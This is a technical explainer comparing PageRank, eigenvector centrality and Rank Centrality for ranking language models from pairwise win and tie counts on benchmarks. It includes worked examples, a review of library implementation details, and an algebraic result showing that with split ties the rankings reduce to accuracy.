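# Ranking AI models from pairwise win and tie counts on a shared benchmark: PageRank, eigenvector centrality and Rank Centrality compared

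## From benchmark answers to win and tie counts

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The usual way to rank models on a benchmark is by accuracy, the share of questions each model answers correctly. Another method, familiar from sport, compares models in pairs. For each pair that answered the same questions, it counts how often each model was right where the other was wrong, then computes a single ranking from the counts for all pairs.

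Several methods can do that last step. PageRank is the best known, because Google's founders devised it to order web pages. Eigenvector centrality comes from the study of social networks, and Rank Centrality from work on noisy pairwise comparisons. Each takes a square table with one row and one column per model and produces one score per model. The three are closely related and often give the same ranking. Whether they must agree with each other and with a ranking by accuracy depends largely on how the analyst treats ties and on whether every pair of models has been compared equally often.

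### Counting wins and ties

The data is a table of trials, each of which is one model's sampled answer to one question, marked right or wrong. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model may solve a question on one trial and fail it on the next. Careful evaluators therefore run many trials. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on mathematics benchmarks of 30 questions each, with 80 trials per model on each question, which gives 48,000 marks per benchmark.

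Now take two models, i and j, and line up their trials: the first trial of i on question one against the first trial of j on question one, and so on through the table. The win count $W_{ij}$ is the number of question-trials that i gets right and j gets wrong, and $W_{ji}$ is the reverse. The tie count $T_{ij}$ is the number on which both are right or both are wrong. With M questions and N trials per question, every comparison falls into one of these bins:

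$$W_{ij} + W_{ji} + T_{ij} = MN$$

So each pair of models in the mathematics study has 30 × 80 = 2,400 comparisons per benchmark. (There are other ways to count. For voting rules, Hariri and colleagues let each question cast one vote, for whichever model solved it on more of the 80 trials. With a single trial per question the two counts coincide.)

A small example is enough to show most of what can happen later. Models A, B and C each answer eight questions once.

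| Number of questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | right | right | wrong |

The accuracies are 5/8 for A, 4/8 for B and 3/8 for C. In the A–B record, A wins the four questions that it solved and B missed, B wins the three that it solved and A missed, and they tie on the remaining one. The A–C and B–C records are computed the same way.

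The ranking methods all need each pair's win and tie counts converted to a rate, and there are two common ways to do this. The split-tie win rate, $(W_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}T_{ij})/(W_{ij} + W_{ji} + T_{ij})$, counts each tie as half a win for each side. The decisive win rate, $W_{ij}/(W_{ij} + W_{ji})$, ignores ties.

| Pair | Wins | Losses | Ties | Split-tie win rate | Decisive win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
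| A against B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4.5/8 = 0.5625 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| A against C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| B against C | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4.5/8 = 0.5625 | 1/1 = 1 |

(Seen from the other side, each rate is one minus the figure shown.)

The two rates nearly agree on A against B and agree exactly on A against C, where there are no ties. They differ much more on B against C. These two models gave the same result on seven of the eight questions, and B won the other. Splitting ties therefore puts B slightly ahead of C, while dropping them gives B a perfect record based on one question.

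It isn't obvious which treatment of ties is right. B and C tie on seven of eight questions, which is decent evidence that they are about equally good, and the decisive rate ignores it. But ties on questions that every model solves are weak evidence about which model is stronger, and they still pull the split-tie rate toward one half. Adding eight trivial questions that A, B and C all get right lowers A's split-tie rate against B from 0.5625 to about 0.53 but leaves its decisive rate at 4/7. The decisive rate is also undefined for two models that tie on every question.

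### Which trial meets which

The number of ties also depends on how one pairs the trials, which has no effect on accuracy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of pairing them. Normally each model draws its own random numbers when it picks words, while in coupled generation all the models use the same ones.

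Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the weaker model picks the right one with probability 0.4 and the stronger with probability 0.5. With independent random numbers, the weaker model wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of comparisons, the stronger wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the other 50% are ties. With coupling and the common kind of sampler the paper assumes, the stronger model is right whenever the weaker one is, so it wins 10% of comparisons, loses none, and ties 90%. Coupling leaves the accuracy gap at 10 points and the stronger model's split-tie win rate at 0.55, but raises its decisive win rate from 0.6 to 1.

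Corvelo Benz and colleagues use a different rate, wins divided by all comparisons, so a tie counts as zero for both models. In an example with three models and two questions, they show that the choice of pairing can change the ranking by this rate, even with unlimited data. Independent sampling gives the order model 3, model 2, model 1, while coupling gives model 1, model 3, model 2. Models 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.695, so the coupled order matches the accuracy order in this example.

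A milder version of the effect appeared in practice, in a test of six Llama models on 500 chat prompts with GPT-4o as the judge. Coupling raised the number of ties between an 8-bit compressed model and its uncompressed original by 24%. The two models shared first place under independent sampling, but only the original ranked first under coupling.

### Complete and sparse comparisons

On a benchmark, every model normally answers every question, so every pair of models is compared equally often. Such data are called complete comparisons. A comparison graph is a network with models as nodes and an edge between every two models that have been compared. With complete comparisons, the graph has every possible edge, and each edge represents the same number of comparisons.

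The best-known voting site is Chatbot Arena, which the research organization LMSYS launched in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) chose pairwise votes because a consistent grading scale is hard to enforce across many users, while anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

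The resulting graph has gaps. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analyzed the votes up to September 2024, which included 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 models, about a fifth of them ties. Only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of models, or 42%, had ever been compared. A later public release from the same platform is smaller, with about 140,000 comparisons among 52 models, only 3,325 of them between the five models with the most data (*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, 2026).

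Ranking models from sparse data requires at least a connected graph, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two models. Without such a chain, the data give no evidence about which of the two is better. Ameli and colleagues assume that the graph is connected.

The number of comparisons per edge is also deliberately uneven. The platform picks the pairs and changes its sampling weights as models are added and removed, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Chiang and colleagues sent more votes to pairs of similar strength, where the outcome is least certain. They corrected for this by weighting each vote inversely to the probability of drawing its pair, so that the scores come out as if every pair had been equally likely. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies a similar weighting and leaves out "both are bad" votes. A benchmark has no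 separate category for these, because two wrong answers count as a tie. In the running example, B and C tie on three questions that both solved and four that both failed, and the tie count does not distinguish between them.

### Why rank from pairs at all

Votes have no answer key, so models cannot be ranked by accuracy and pairwise comparisons are the only data available. The case for using them is weaker on a benchmark, where accuracy is available and easy to understand. Hariri and colleagues rank models by average accuracy over all 80 trials as their reference, partly because it requires so few assumptions.

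The main argument for comparing models in pairs is that a win over a strong model might deserve more credit than a win over a weak one. In the running example, C has only three right answers, but all three came on questions that A, the most accurate model, got wrong. Accuracy counts every right answer equally, but a method that weights wins by the strength of the loser may give C more credit for these three.

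This reasoning is natural in chess, where a strong opponent makes winning harder. It applies only partly to benchmarks, because the models never play each other. A's failure on a question did not make it harder for C. The failure is at most a sign that the question was hard, and not a very reliable one, because B solved the same three questions, and the four questions that two of the three models failed were the ones only A solved. Extra credit for beating A is therefore defensible if strong models fail mostly on hard questions, but arbitrary if they have odd weaknesses.

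### Random walks, eigenvectors and strengths

Weighting wins by the loser's strength is circular, because the loser's strength depends on its own wins, which are weighted the same way. The ranking methods handle this by finding scores that are consistent with one another.

One way to find them is a random walk. Picture a walker who stands at one model at a time and at each step either stays put or moves to another model, with a bias toward models that win. Say there are two models, X and Y, and X has won three quarters of their comparisons. From Y, the walker moves to X with probability 0.3; from X, it moves to Y with probability 0.1. The table of these probabilities is the transition matrix:

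| | to X | to Y |
|---|---|---|
| from X | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| from Y | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the walker starts at Y, the chance of finding it at X is 0.3 after one step, 0.48 after two and 0.588 after three, and it keeps rising toward 0.75. At 0.75 the flow balances, because 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 leaves X at each step and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 arrives. The long-run shares, 0.75 for X and 0.25 for Y, are the stationary distribution. They serve as the scores, and here their ratio matches the 3-to-1 record. As long as the walker can get from every model to every other, the stationary distribution is unique and does not depend on where the walker starts.

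Eigenvectors generalize stationary distributions. Any table of non-negative numbers can be used to update scores. For example, X's new score might be 3 times its old score plus 2 times Y's, while Y's new score is X's old score plus 2 times its own. Starting from 1 and 1, the scores become 5 and 3, then 21 and 11, then 85 and 43, and their ratio approaches 2 to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 become 8 and 4, which is 4 times the original pair. A list of scores that the table only rescales is an eigenvector, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. A stationary distribution is a leading eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, because the walker's total probability stays constant.

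The Bradley–Terry model reaches scores by a different route, through an explicit assumption about chance. It gives every model a positive strength s and supposes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Strengths of 3 and 1 again mean that the first AI model wins three comparisons in four. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would mean the same thing. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which makes each AI model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model and previously used the Elo ratings of chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling of the comparisons.

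The formula does not account for ties. One can leave them out or count each as half a win for both models, as the Arena did. Some extensions of the model give ties their own probability, but Ameli and colleagues found that the classic ones mispredicted the Arena's tie rates by more than 10%.

Missing wins can also cause problems. If B and C were the only models in the running example, B would have one win and no losses, and its fitted strength would grow toward infinity. Including A prevents this, because C has beaten A and A has beaten B.

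### Comparing two rankings

Two methods applied to the same counts may give two orderings, and the standard measure of how far these agree is Kendall's tau-b. It goes through all pairs of models and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Write $p$ for the number of pairs in the same order and $q$ for the number in opposite order. Let $u_1$ be the number of pairs that the first ranking separates, leaving out those it puts level, and $u_2$ the same for the second ranking:

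$$\tau_b = \frac{p - q}{\sqrt{u_1 u_2}}$$

Tau-b is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With three models, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau-b is 1/3. If the second ranking instead has A first and B and C tied for second, two pairs agree, none disagree, and tau-b is 2/√6, about 0.82.

The same swap lowers tau-b far less in a longer list. Among 20 models there are 190 pairs, so swapping two neighbors lowers tau-b only from 1 to 188/190, or about 0.989. If neither ranking has ties, a tau-b of 0.95 for 20 models means that about five of the 190 pairs are in the opposite order.

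## How each method builds its matrix and its scores

All three methods can start from the same table of win rates. Write $p_{ij}$ for model i's win rate against model j. With ties split, the running example gives these rates, in sixteenths to keep the arithmetic exact:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9/16 | 10/16 |
| B | 7/16 | – | 9/16 |
| C | 6/16 | 7/16 | – |

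Each row shows how one model did against the others, so column j shows how the others did against model j. The sum of column j is model j's loss total, $c_j$. The loss totals here are 13/16 for A, 16/16 for B and 19/16 for C.

The methods differ in how they change this table before computing scores, mainly in what they divide the columns by and what they put on the diagonal. All of them then usually use power iteration to find the leading eigenvector. Power iteration starts from equal scores and updates them repeatedly, rescaling them to add up to 1 after each step, until they stop changing. It fails in a few cases described below.

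### Eigenvector centrality

Vigna (2009), in *Spectral Ranking*, traces this method back to a paper on chess tournaments that the mathematician Edmund Landau published in 1895. Tournament organizers already recorded results in a square table, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and ranked the players by their row sums. (Counting a tie as half a win is therefore at least as old as these tables.) In 1873 the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed a refinement: replace each player's score with the sum of the scores of the opponents he beat, plus half the scores of those he drew with. According to Vigna, Landau noticed that one can repeat this step as often as one likes and that the ranking may depend on where one stops. He asked instead for scores that the step leaves unchanged apart from a common multiplier:

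$$\lambda v_i = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the score of model i and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. A model's score is proportional to the sum of its win rates, each weighted by the opponent's score. The scores form the leading eigenvector of the win-rate table with zeros on the diagonal.

In 1895 nobody knew whether such scores always existed. Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius worked out the theory of non-negative matrices a few years later, and in 1915 Landau used it to show that the method gives a sensible result. He also printed an example, from his correspondence with Perron, in which tiny changes to the table led to paradoxical scores. Vigna interprets this as Landau dismissing his own method.

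Teh-Hsing Wei rediscovered the idea in a 1952 doctoral thesis on ranking, and the statistician Maurice Kendall made it popular, so it is known in the sports literature as the "Kendall–Wei ranking", according to *Axioms for Centrality* (2013). Keener's 1993 paper on ranking football teams is a common modern reference.

For the running example, power iteration starts from equal scores. The first step gives the row sums, 19/16, 16/16 and 13/16, which are shares of 0.396, 0.333 and 0.271. A's share then moves to 0.365, 0.380 and 0.373 before settling at 0.375. The final scores are 0.375 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.291 for C, with a multiplier of about 0.984. As a check, (9/16 × 0.333 + 10/16 × 0.291) / 0.984 = 0.375, which matches A's score.

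The final scores are closer together than the row sums. No model plays against itself, so A, the strongest, faces the weakest opponents on average, and C faces the strongest. Weighting wins by the opponent's score therefore lowers A's score and raises C's. *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank* (2022) shows the same effect in a small chess tournament, where the fourth player had beaten the winner and that win counted for more with each step.

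The zeros on the diagonal have a less welcome consequence, which is easiest to see with two models. Suppose again that X wins three quarters of its comparisons with Y. Each model has only the other to draw a score from, so

$$\lambda v_X = \tfrac{3}{4} v_Y, \qquad \lambda v_Y = \tfrac{1}{4} v_X$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $v_X^2 = 3 v_Y^2$, so a 3-to-1 record produces scores in the ratio √3 to 1, or 0.634 and 0.366. Power iteration starting from equal shares never reaches these scores. It alternates forever between equal shares and shares of 0.75 and 0.25. This alternation cannot happen with three or more models and no zero win rates.

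A player who wins every game causes a different failure. If X always beats Y, Y's score is zero because Y has no wins, and X's score is zero because all its wins are over Y. Landau avoided this by counting a win by the unbeaten player as $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, for a small $\varepsilon$. The problem is rare on a benchmark when ties are split, because a single question that both models solve or both fail gives the weaker model half a win.

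### PageRank

PageRank treats a link between web pages as an endorsement of the page it leads to, and an endorsement from an important page counts for more. A page's endorsement is divided among its links, so each link counts for less when the page has more of them.

To apply this to models, one draws a link from each loser to each model that beat it, weighted by the win rate. Each column of the win-rate table belongs to one loser, so dividing each column by its sum, the loss total, gives every loser the same total weight. According to *Axioms for Centrality*, the sociologist John Seeley spread each member's endorsement this way in 1949, decades before the web, using a table of which children in a group liked which others.

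For the running example, division turns the columns into these transition probabilities:

| | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| to A | 0 | 9/16 | 10/19 |
| to B | 7/13 | 0 | 9/19 |
| to C | 6/13 | 7/16 | 0 |

PageRank then adds damping. With probability d, usually 0.85, the walker follows a link, and otherwise it jumps to a model picked at random. With L models, the scores satisfy

$$r_i = \frac{1-d}{L} + d \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{p_{ij}}{c_j}\, r_j$$

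One can view this as a stationary distribution, since the jumps add a small constant to every transition probability. In *PageRank Beyond the Web*, Gleich prefers to view it as a system of linear equations, partly because that makes it immediately clear that exactly one solution exists. Either way, one computes the scores by repeatedly putting the current values into the right-hand side to get new ones. Each pass multiplies the error by at most d, so after 100 passes at d = 0.85 less than a ten-millionth of the starting error remains.

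The scores at d = 0.85 are 0.351 for A, 0.336 for B and 0.313 for C. Without damping they are 0.353, 0.337 and 0.310, and at d = 0.5 they are 0.345, 0.335 and 0.320. Damping pulls all the scores toward 1/3. On the web, it keeps a walker that follows links from getting stuck in a closed group of pages. In this example every model has a positive win rate against every other, so the walker can reach every model and the undamped scores are already well defined.

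The PageRank scores are close together mostly because of the division by column sums. This division keeps the proportions in which a model loses to each opponent but discards how much it loses overall. The walker therefore leaves A as readily as C, despite A's small loss total, and stays at a model only when a random jump happens to land there.

The effect is most extreme with only two models. If X beats Y in three quarters of their comparisons, both still get a PageRank of 0.5, because each is the other's only opponent, so every step from X leads to Y and every step from Y leads to X. They would get the same scores if X won 99% of the time, since the win rate cancels out in the division.

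With three models, the scores indirectly recover some of the lost information, because how often a model receives the walker depends on how the other models' losses are divided. A gets 9/16 of the steps leaving B and 10/19 of those leaving C, both more than half. But the differences are small, and A's lead over C, 0.351 to 0.313, is the smallest among the three methods here.

### Rank Centrality

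Sahand Negahban, Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah designed *Rank Centrality* (2012) for noisy comparisons between pairs of items, such as players, books or films. Their stated goal was a simple algorithm that uses only the comparisons and, when the data come from a probability model, does as well as methods that know that model. Like PageRank, it uses a random walk, but it divides by a different quantity.

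Let $d_{\max}$ be the largest number of opponents that any model has faced. (It has nothing to do with the damping factor d.) A walker at model i moves to an opponent j with probability

$$P_{i \to j} = \frac{p_{ji}}{d_{\max}}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. No loss total can exceed $d_{\max}$, so the probabilities of leaving never add up to more than 1. Every column gets the same divisor, and the remainder goes on the diagonal as a self-loop, a step that leads back to the same model. In the running example each model has two opponents, so all entries of the win-rate table are halved:

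| | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| to A | 19/32 | 9/32 | 10/32 |
| to B | 7/32 | 16/32 | 9/32 |
| to C | 6/32 | 7/32 | 13/32 |

In the first column, Rank Centrality's walker leaves A for B and C in the ratio 7 to 6, as PageRank's does, but it stays at A more than half the time. At C it stays for only 13 steps in 32. A model's loss total, which PageRank discards, determines how long the walker stays at that model.

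Setting the flow out of each model equal to the flow into it gives the equation for the scores:

$$c_i\, \pi_i = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}\, \pi_j$$

The right-hand side is the same sum of weighted win rates as in eigenvector centrality, but on the left each model's own loss total replaces the common multiplier $\lambda$. Each model's score is therefore this sum divided by its loss total, which benefits models with few losses. The scores are 0.421 for A, 0.326 for B and 0.253 for C, a much wider spread than with the other two methods.

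The authors chose the uniform divisor because of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that its assumption holds and that there are enough comparisons for the observed win rates to match the probabilities it gives. If the walker is at each model with probability proportional to its strength, the flow from i to j is proportional to

$$s_i \times \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \cdot \frac{s_j}{s_i+s_j}$$

This expression is symmetric in i and j, so the flow from j to i equals the flow from i to j. Because this balance holds for every pair, the strengths are the stationary distribution. Dividing each column by its own sum would generally break the balance, because the flow from i would be multiplied by $1/c_i$ and the flow from j by $1/c_j$.

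Rank Centrality scores, unlike the others, can therefore be read as strengths in the Bradley–Terry formula. For A against B, the formula gives 0.421/(0.421 + 0.326), or about 0.563, and the observed win rate is 0.5625. For A against C, it gives 0.624, and the observed rate is 0.625. Using eigenvector scores in the same formula would predict that A wins only 56% of its comparisons with C, and using PageRank scores would predict 53%. With two models and a 3-to-1 record, Rank Centrality gives scores of exactly 0.75 and 0.25. The fit isn't always this close, since real win rates need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and limited data can also make the scores inaccurate.

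Negahban and colleagues also give a smoothed version of the method for pairs with few comparisons. It estimates each win rate as if the pair had some extra, evenly divided results. They suggest adding one win for each side when there is no better guess. Their analysis of the 2002 NASCAR stock-car season shows why smoothing can be needed. Without it, the method ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second among 83 drivers. Each had entered only one race and finished well in it.

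### The same name can mean different matrices

Textbook definitions leave several choices open, and software fills them in differently. Even the broad label "random walk on the win rates" covers methods with very different results. Negahban and colleagues list four walks, called MC1 to MC4, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2001, in a version for pairwise comparisons. Applied to the running example with ties split, they give:

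| Walk | Rule for leaving a model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | go to any model that has ever beaten it, all equally likely | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| MC2 | go to a winner in proportion to its win rate, and never stay | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.310 |
| MC3 | as in Rank Centrality, but divide by the model's own number of opponents | 0.421 | 0.326 | 0.253 |
| MC4 | go only to models that win at least half of their comparisons with it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

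MC1 ignores how often a model wins, so it cannot separate three models that have all beaten each other. MC4 uses only which model has the majority in each pair. A has the majority against both other models, so the random walk eventually reaches A and stays there. MC2 is PageRank without damping, and MC3 is the same as Rank Centrality whenever all models have the same number of opponents, as on any complete benchmark.

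Similar differences exist between two libraries that people use to rank language models. Scorio is the open-source library that Hariri and colleagues released with their study of mathematics benchmarks. It takes a complete table of right and wrong marks and computes the pairwise counts itself. Evalica, which Ustalov (2024), in *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica*, introduced, is meant mainly for preference data. Its input is a list of comparisons, each with two models and an outcome of "X won", "Y won" or "tie". It has an eigenvector method and PageRank but no Rank Centrality. The defaults are as follows, with Evalica's taken from its code and from Evalica's *Linear Algebra* documentation:

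| Method in the library | Matrix starts from | A tie counts as | Random jumps | Stops when scores change by less than | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorio, PageRank | win rates | half a win, fixed | yes, d = 0.85 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Scorio, "spectral" | win rates | half a win, fixed | no | 10⁻¹² | 10,000 |
| Scorio, Rank Centrality | win rates | half a win, or nothing if the user asks | optional, off | 10⁻¹² | 10,000 |
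| Evalica, eigenvector | raw counts | half a win, adjustable | no | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Evalica, PageRank | raw counts | half a win, adjustable | yes, d = 0.85 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |

#### Self-loops

Scorio's "spectral" method differs from the eigenvector method above because its code puts each row's sum on the diagonal, where the textbook matrix has zeros. In the running example, the diagonal entries are 19/16, 16/16 and 13/16, and the scores are 0.421, 0.326 and 0.253 instead of 0.375, 0.333 and 0.291. The documentation would lead a reader to expect the eigenvector method, since it describes the method as spectral centrality of the win probabilities and cites Keener's football paper and Vigna.

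These are the Rank Centrality scores. With the new diagonal, every column of the matrix adds up to 2, and dividing the matrix by 2 gives Rank Centrality's transition probabilities shown earlier. The two methods give the same scores on any complete benchmark with ties split. So if a study that uses Scorio reports that "spectral" and Rank Centrality rank its models identically, their agreement is not evidence that the ranking is robust, because the library has computed the same scores twice.

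In the two-model example, the self-loops stop power iteration from alternating, and the scores become 0.75 and 0.25. They also fix the case of a model that always wins, where the plain eigenvector method gives scores of zero.

#### Rates or raw counts

Scorio uses split-tie win rates. Evalica's Python code passes both methods a matrix of counts, wins plus half the ties, without dividing by the number of comparisons. This doesn't affect the scores on a complete benchmark, where each count is the rate times the same number of comparisons (eight in the running example). Multiplying every entry by the same factor changes neither the eigenvector nor the columns once each is divided by its sum.

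Scores computed from raw counts can change a lot when some pairs meet more often than others. Suppose A and B had been compared 80 times instead of 8, with all win rates unchanged. A's record against B would be 45–35, while A against C would stay at 5–3 and B against C at 4.5–3.5. The leading eigenvector of these counts gives A 0.492, B 0.434 and C 0.074. C's score falls from 0.291 even though C did exactly as well as before against both opponents. PageRank on the raw counts also lowers C's score, from 0.313 to 0.107. Rank Centrality's scores don't change, because it uses win rates and the number of opponents, not the number of comparisons.

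A result from 80 comparisons arguably deserves more trust than one from eight, but raw counts also raise the scores of both A and B. When each wins about half of many comparisons, each gets many wins over a highly scored opponent. If a voting site deliberately shows some pairs more often, the scores therefore reflect its sampling policy as well as the models' strength.

For pairs of models that were never compared, Scorio's PageRank and "spectral" code sets the win rate to 0.5, as if they had tied, while its Rank Centrality code leaves them unconnected unless smoothing is on. A full table of marks has no such pairs, so the difference matters only if someone adapts the code to sparse data.

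#### Columns that add up to zero

PageRank's division by column sums fails for a model that has never lost or tied, because its column contains only zeros. Web pages with no outgoing links cause the same problem. The documentation of webgraph-algo, a software library for analyzing large networks, describes two standard repairs. One lets the walker go from such a page to any page with equal probability. The other uses the same probabilities as the random jumps. The two are the same when the jumps are uniform, which is the default in Scorio. Scorio uses equal probabilities for all-zero columns even when the jumps are not uniform.

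The repair can have odd effects in small comparisons. Scorio's documentation includes an example with two models, one always right and the other always wrong. The first model's column is empty, so the code fills both entries with 1/2, and the PageRank scores are about 0.649 and 0.351. A model that won 99.9% of the time would have a non-empty column and, as shown above, would tie with its opponent at 0.5. The repair therefore makes the winner's score jump from 0.5 to about 0.649 when its win rate reaches exactly 100%.

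#### Ties and smoothing

Evalica and Scorio both count a tie as half a win by default. In Evalica, the user can set the weight of a tie to any number, including zero. Since Evalica's matrix holds counts, a weight of zero removes the ties but doesn't convert the remaining counts into decisive win rates. Scorio lets the user ignore ties only in Rank Centrality. It then computes decisive win rates, and stops with an error if the remaining comparisons no longer connect all the models.

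Rank Centrality in Scorio also takes a smoothing number, zero by default, which it adds to every model's win count against every other model. Setting it to 1 in the running example turns A's 4.5 wins out of 8 against B into 5.5 out of 10, so the win rate falls from 0.5625 to 0.55. The scores move closer together, from 0.421, 0.326 and 0.253 to 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269. With 2,400 comparisons per pair, the same setting would change each win rate by at most 0.0005. A second option, also off by default, mixes in random jumps, as PageRank does.

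Evalica uses its "tolerance" parameter both as the stopping threshold and as the replacement for matrix entries that are not valid numbers. The parameter does no smoothing, so a pair with zero wins keeps its zero.

### The three constructions compared

The table uses the standard definitions, where i is the winner and j is the loser of a pair. It assumes complete comparisons and splits ties between the two models.

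| | Eigenvector centrality | PageRank | Rank Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for i beating j | $p_{ij}$ | $p_{ij}/c_j$ | $p_{ij}/d_{\max}$ |
| Diagonal entry for j | 0 | 0 | $1 - c_j/d_{\max}$ |
| Sum of column j | $c_j$ | 1 | 1 |
| Random jumps | none | with probability $1-d$ | none |
| Equation for the scores | $\lambda v_i = \sum_j p_{ij} v_j$ | $r_i = \frac{1-d}{L} + d\sum_j \frac{p_{ij}}{c_j} r_j$ | $c_i \pi_i = \sum_j p_{ij} \pi_j$ |
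| Scores of A, B, C | 0.375, 0.333, 0.291 | 0.351, 0.336, 0.313 | 0.421, 0.326, 0.253 |
| Scores of two models with a 3-to-1 record | 0.634, 0.366 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |

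## What algebra proves when ties are split

Suppose every model has answered every question and each tie counts as half a win for both sides. A few lines of algebra then show that eigenvector centrality and Rank Centrality always rank the models by accuracy. PageRank usually does too, but it can put a less accurate model first, and we can work out exactly when.

### Win rates contain only accuracies

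Write $p_i$ for the accuracy of model i, its share of right answers over all $MN$ question-trials. (With two subscripts, $p_{ij}$ is still the win rate of i against j.) Model i's right answers fall into two groups. On some question-trials j was wrong, and these are the wins $W_{ij}$. On the others j was right as well. If $R_{ij}$ is the number of question-trials that both got right, then

$$MN\,p_i = W_{ij} + R_{ij}, \qquad MN\,p_j = W_{ji} + R_{ij}$$

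Subtracting one equation from the other removes $R_{ij}$:

$$W_{ij} - W_{ji} = MN\,(p_i - p_j)$$

So the surplus of wins over losses is the number of comparisons times the accuracy gap. Since wins, losses and ties add up to $MN$, a model's wins plus half its ties equal $\tfrac{1}{2}(MN + W_{ij} - W_{ji})$. Dividing by $MN$ gives the split-tie win rate:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_i - p_j}{2}$$

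In the running example, A's accuracy is 5/8 and B's is 4/8. Half the gap is 1/16, so A's win rate against B is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, as in the earlier table.

The win-rate table therefore contains only accuracies, not which questions each model solved, and this undercuts the main reason for comparing models in pairs. C's three right answers all came on questions that A missed, but when ties are split, no method that starts from win rates can give C extra credit for them. Suppose C had instead solved three of the four questions that only A solved. A would have two wins over C, no losses and six ties, for a win rate of (2 + 3)/8 = 5/8, the same as when it had five wins and three losses. B's win rate against C doesn't change either.

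The split-tie win rate also doesn't depend on how the analyst pairs the trials. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, coupling the random numbers raised the share of ties from 50% to 90% but left the split-tie win rate at 0.55. The rate stayed the same because the formula uses only the two accuracies, which were 0.5 and 0.4 under both kinds of sampling.

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, cannot occur, because model i has a win rate above one half against j exactly when i is more accurate, and accuracies can be put in order. The margins also add up. A's win rate exceeds one half by 0.0625 against B, B's by 0.0625 against C, and A's by the sum, 0.125, against C.

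Scorio's smoothing option for Rank Centrality has the same effect as adding questions that every model solves. Such questions shrink all the accuracy gaps by the same factor, so they move all win rates toward one half without changing the order of the models. Smoothing adds a fixed number to both models' wins in each pair, which is the same as adding twice that number of ties. In the eight-question example, a smoothing value of 1 is equivalent to two extra questions that every model gets right.

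One more formula is useful below. Let m be the mean accuracy of the L models. Putting the accuracies into the loss total $c_i$ gives

$$c_i + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{L}{2}\,(1 + m - p_i)$$

The left side has an extra half because it is easier to sum over all L models than over L − 1, and the win-rate formula gives one half for a model against itself. For model A in the running example, the right side is 1.5 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.625) = 1.3125, so the loss total is 1.3125 − 0.5 = 0.8125, or 13/16.

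### Eigenvector scores are a straight line in accuracy

Eigenvector centrality, in the textbook version with zeros on the diagonal, requires scores that satisfy $\lambda v_i = \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij} v_j$. Add $\tfrac{1}{2} v_i$ to both sides. The sum on the right then runs over all the models, and the win rates can be replaced with accuracies:

$$\left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) v_i = \sum_{j} \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_i - p_j}{2}\right) v_j = \frac{1 + p_i - a}{2}$$

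The last step uses the fact that the scores add up to 1. The letter a stands for $\sum_j p_j v_j$, the average accuracy when each model counts in proportion to its score. This is the same number for every model, and so is $\lambda$. The score is therefore

$$v_i = \frac{1 + p_i - a}{2\lambda + 1}$$

which is a straight line in $p_i$ with a positive slope. A more accurate model always gets a higher score, equally accurate models get equal scores, and equal steps in accuracy give equal steps in score. In the running example the accuracies are 0.625, 0.5 and 0.375, and the scores of 0.375, 0.333 and 0.291 are also evenly spaced.

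One can go further and find the scores without any power iteration. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the accuracies and write k for $1 + m - a$. Summing the scores over all models gives $2\lambda + 1 = Lk$, so

$$v_i = \frac{1}{L}\left(1 + \frac{p_i - m}{k}\right)$$

Multiplying each score by $p_i$ and summing gives $a = m + \sigma^2/k$. Since $a$ also equals $1 + m - k$, it follows that $k(1-k) = \sigma^2$. The leading eigenvector corresponds to the larger solution, $k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\sigma^2}\right)$. In the running example, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0104 and $k$ is about 0.989, so A's score is $\tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 0.125/0.989)$, or 0.375.

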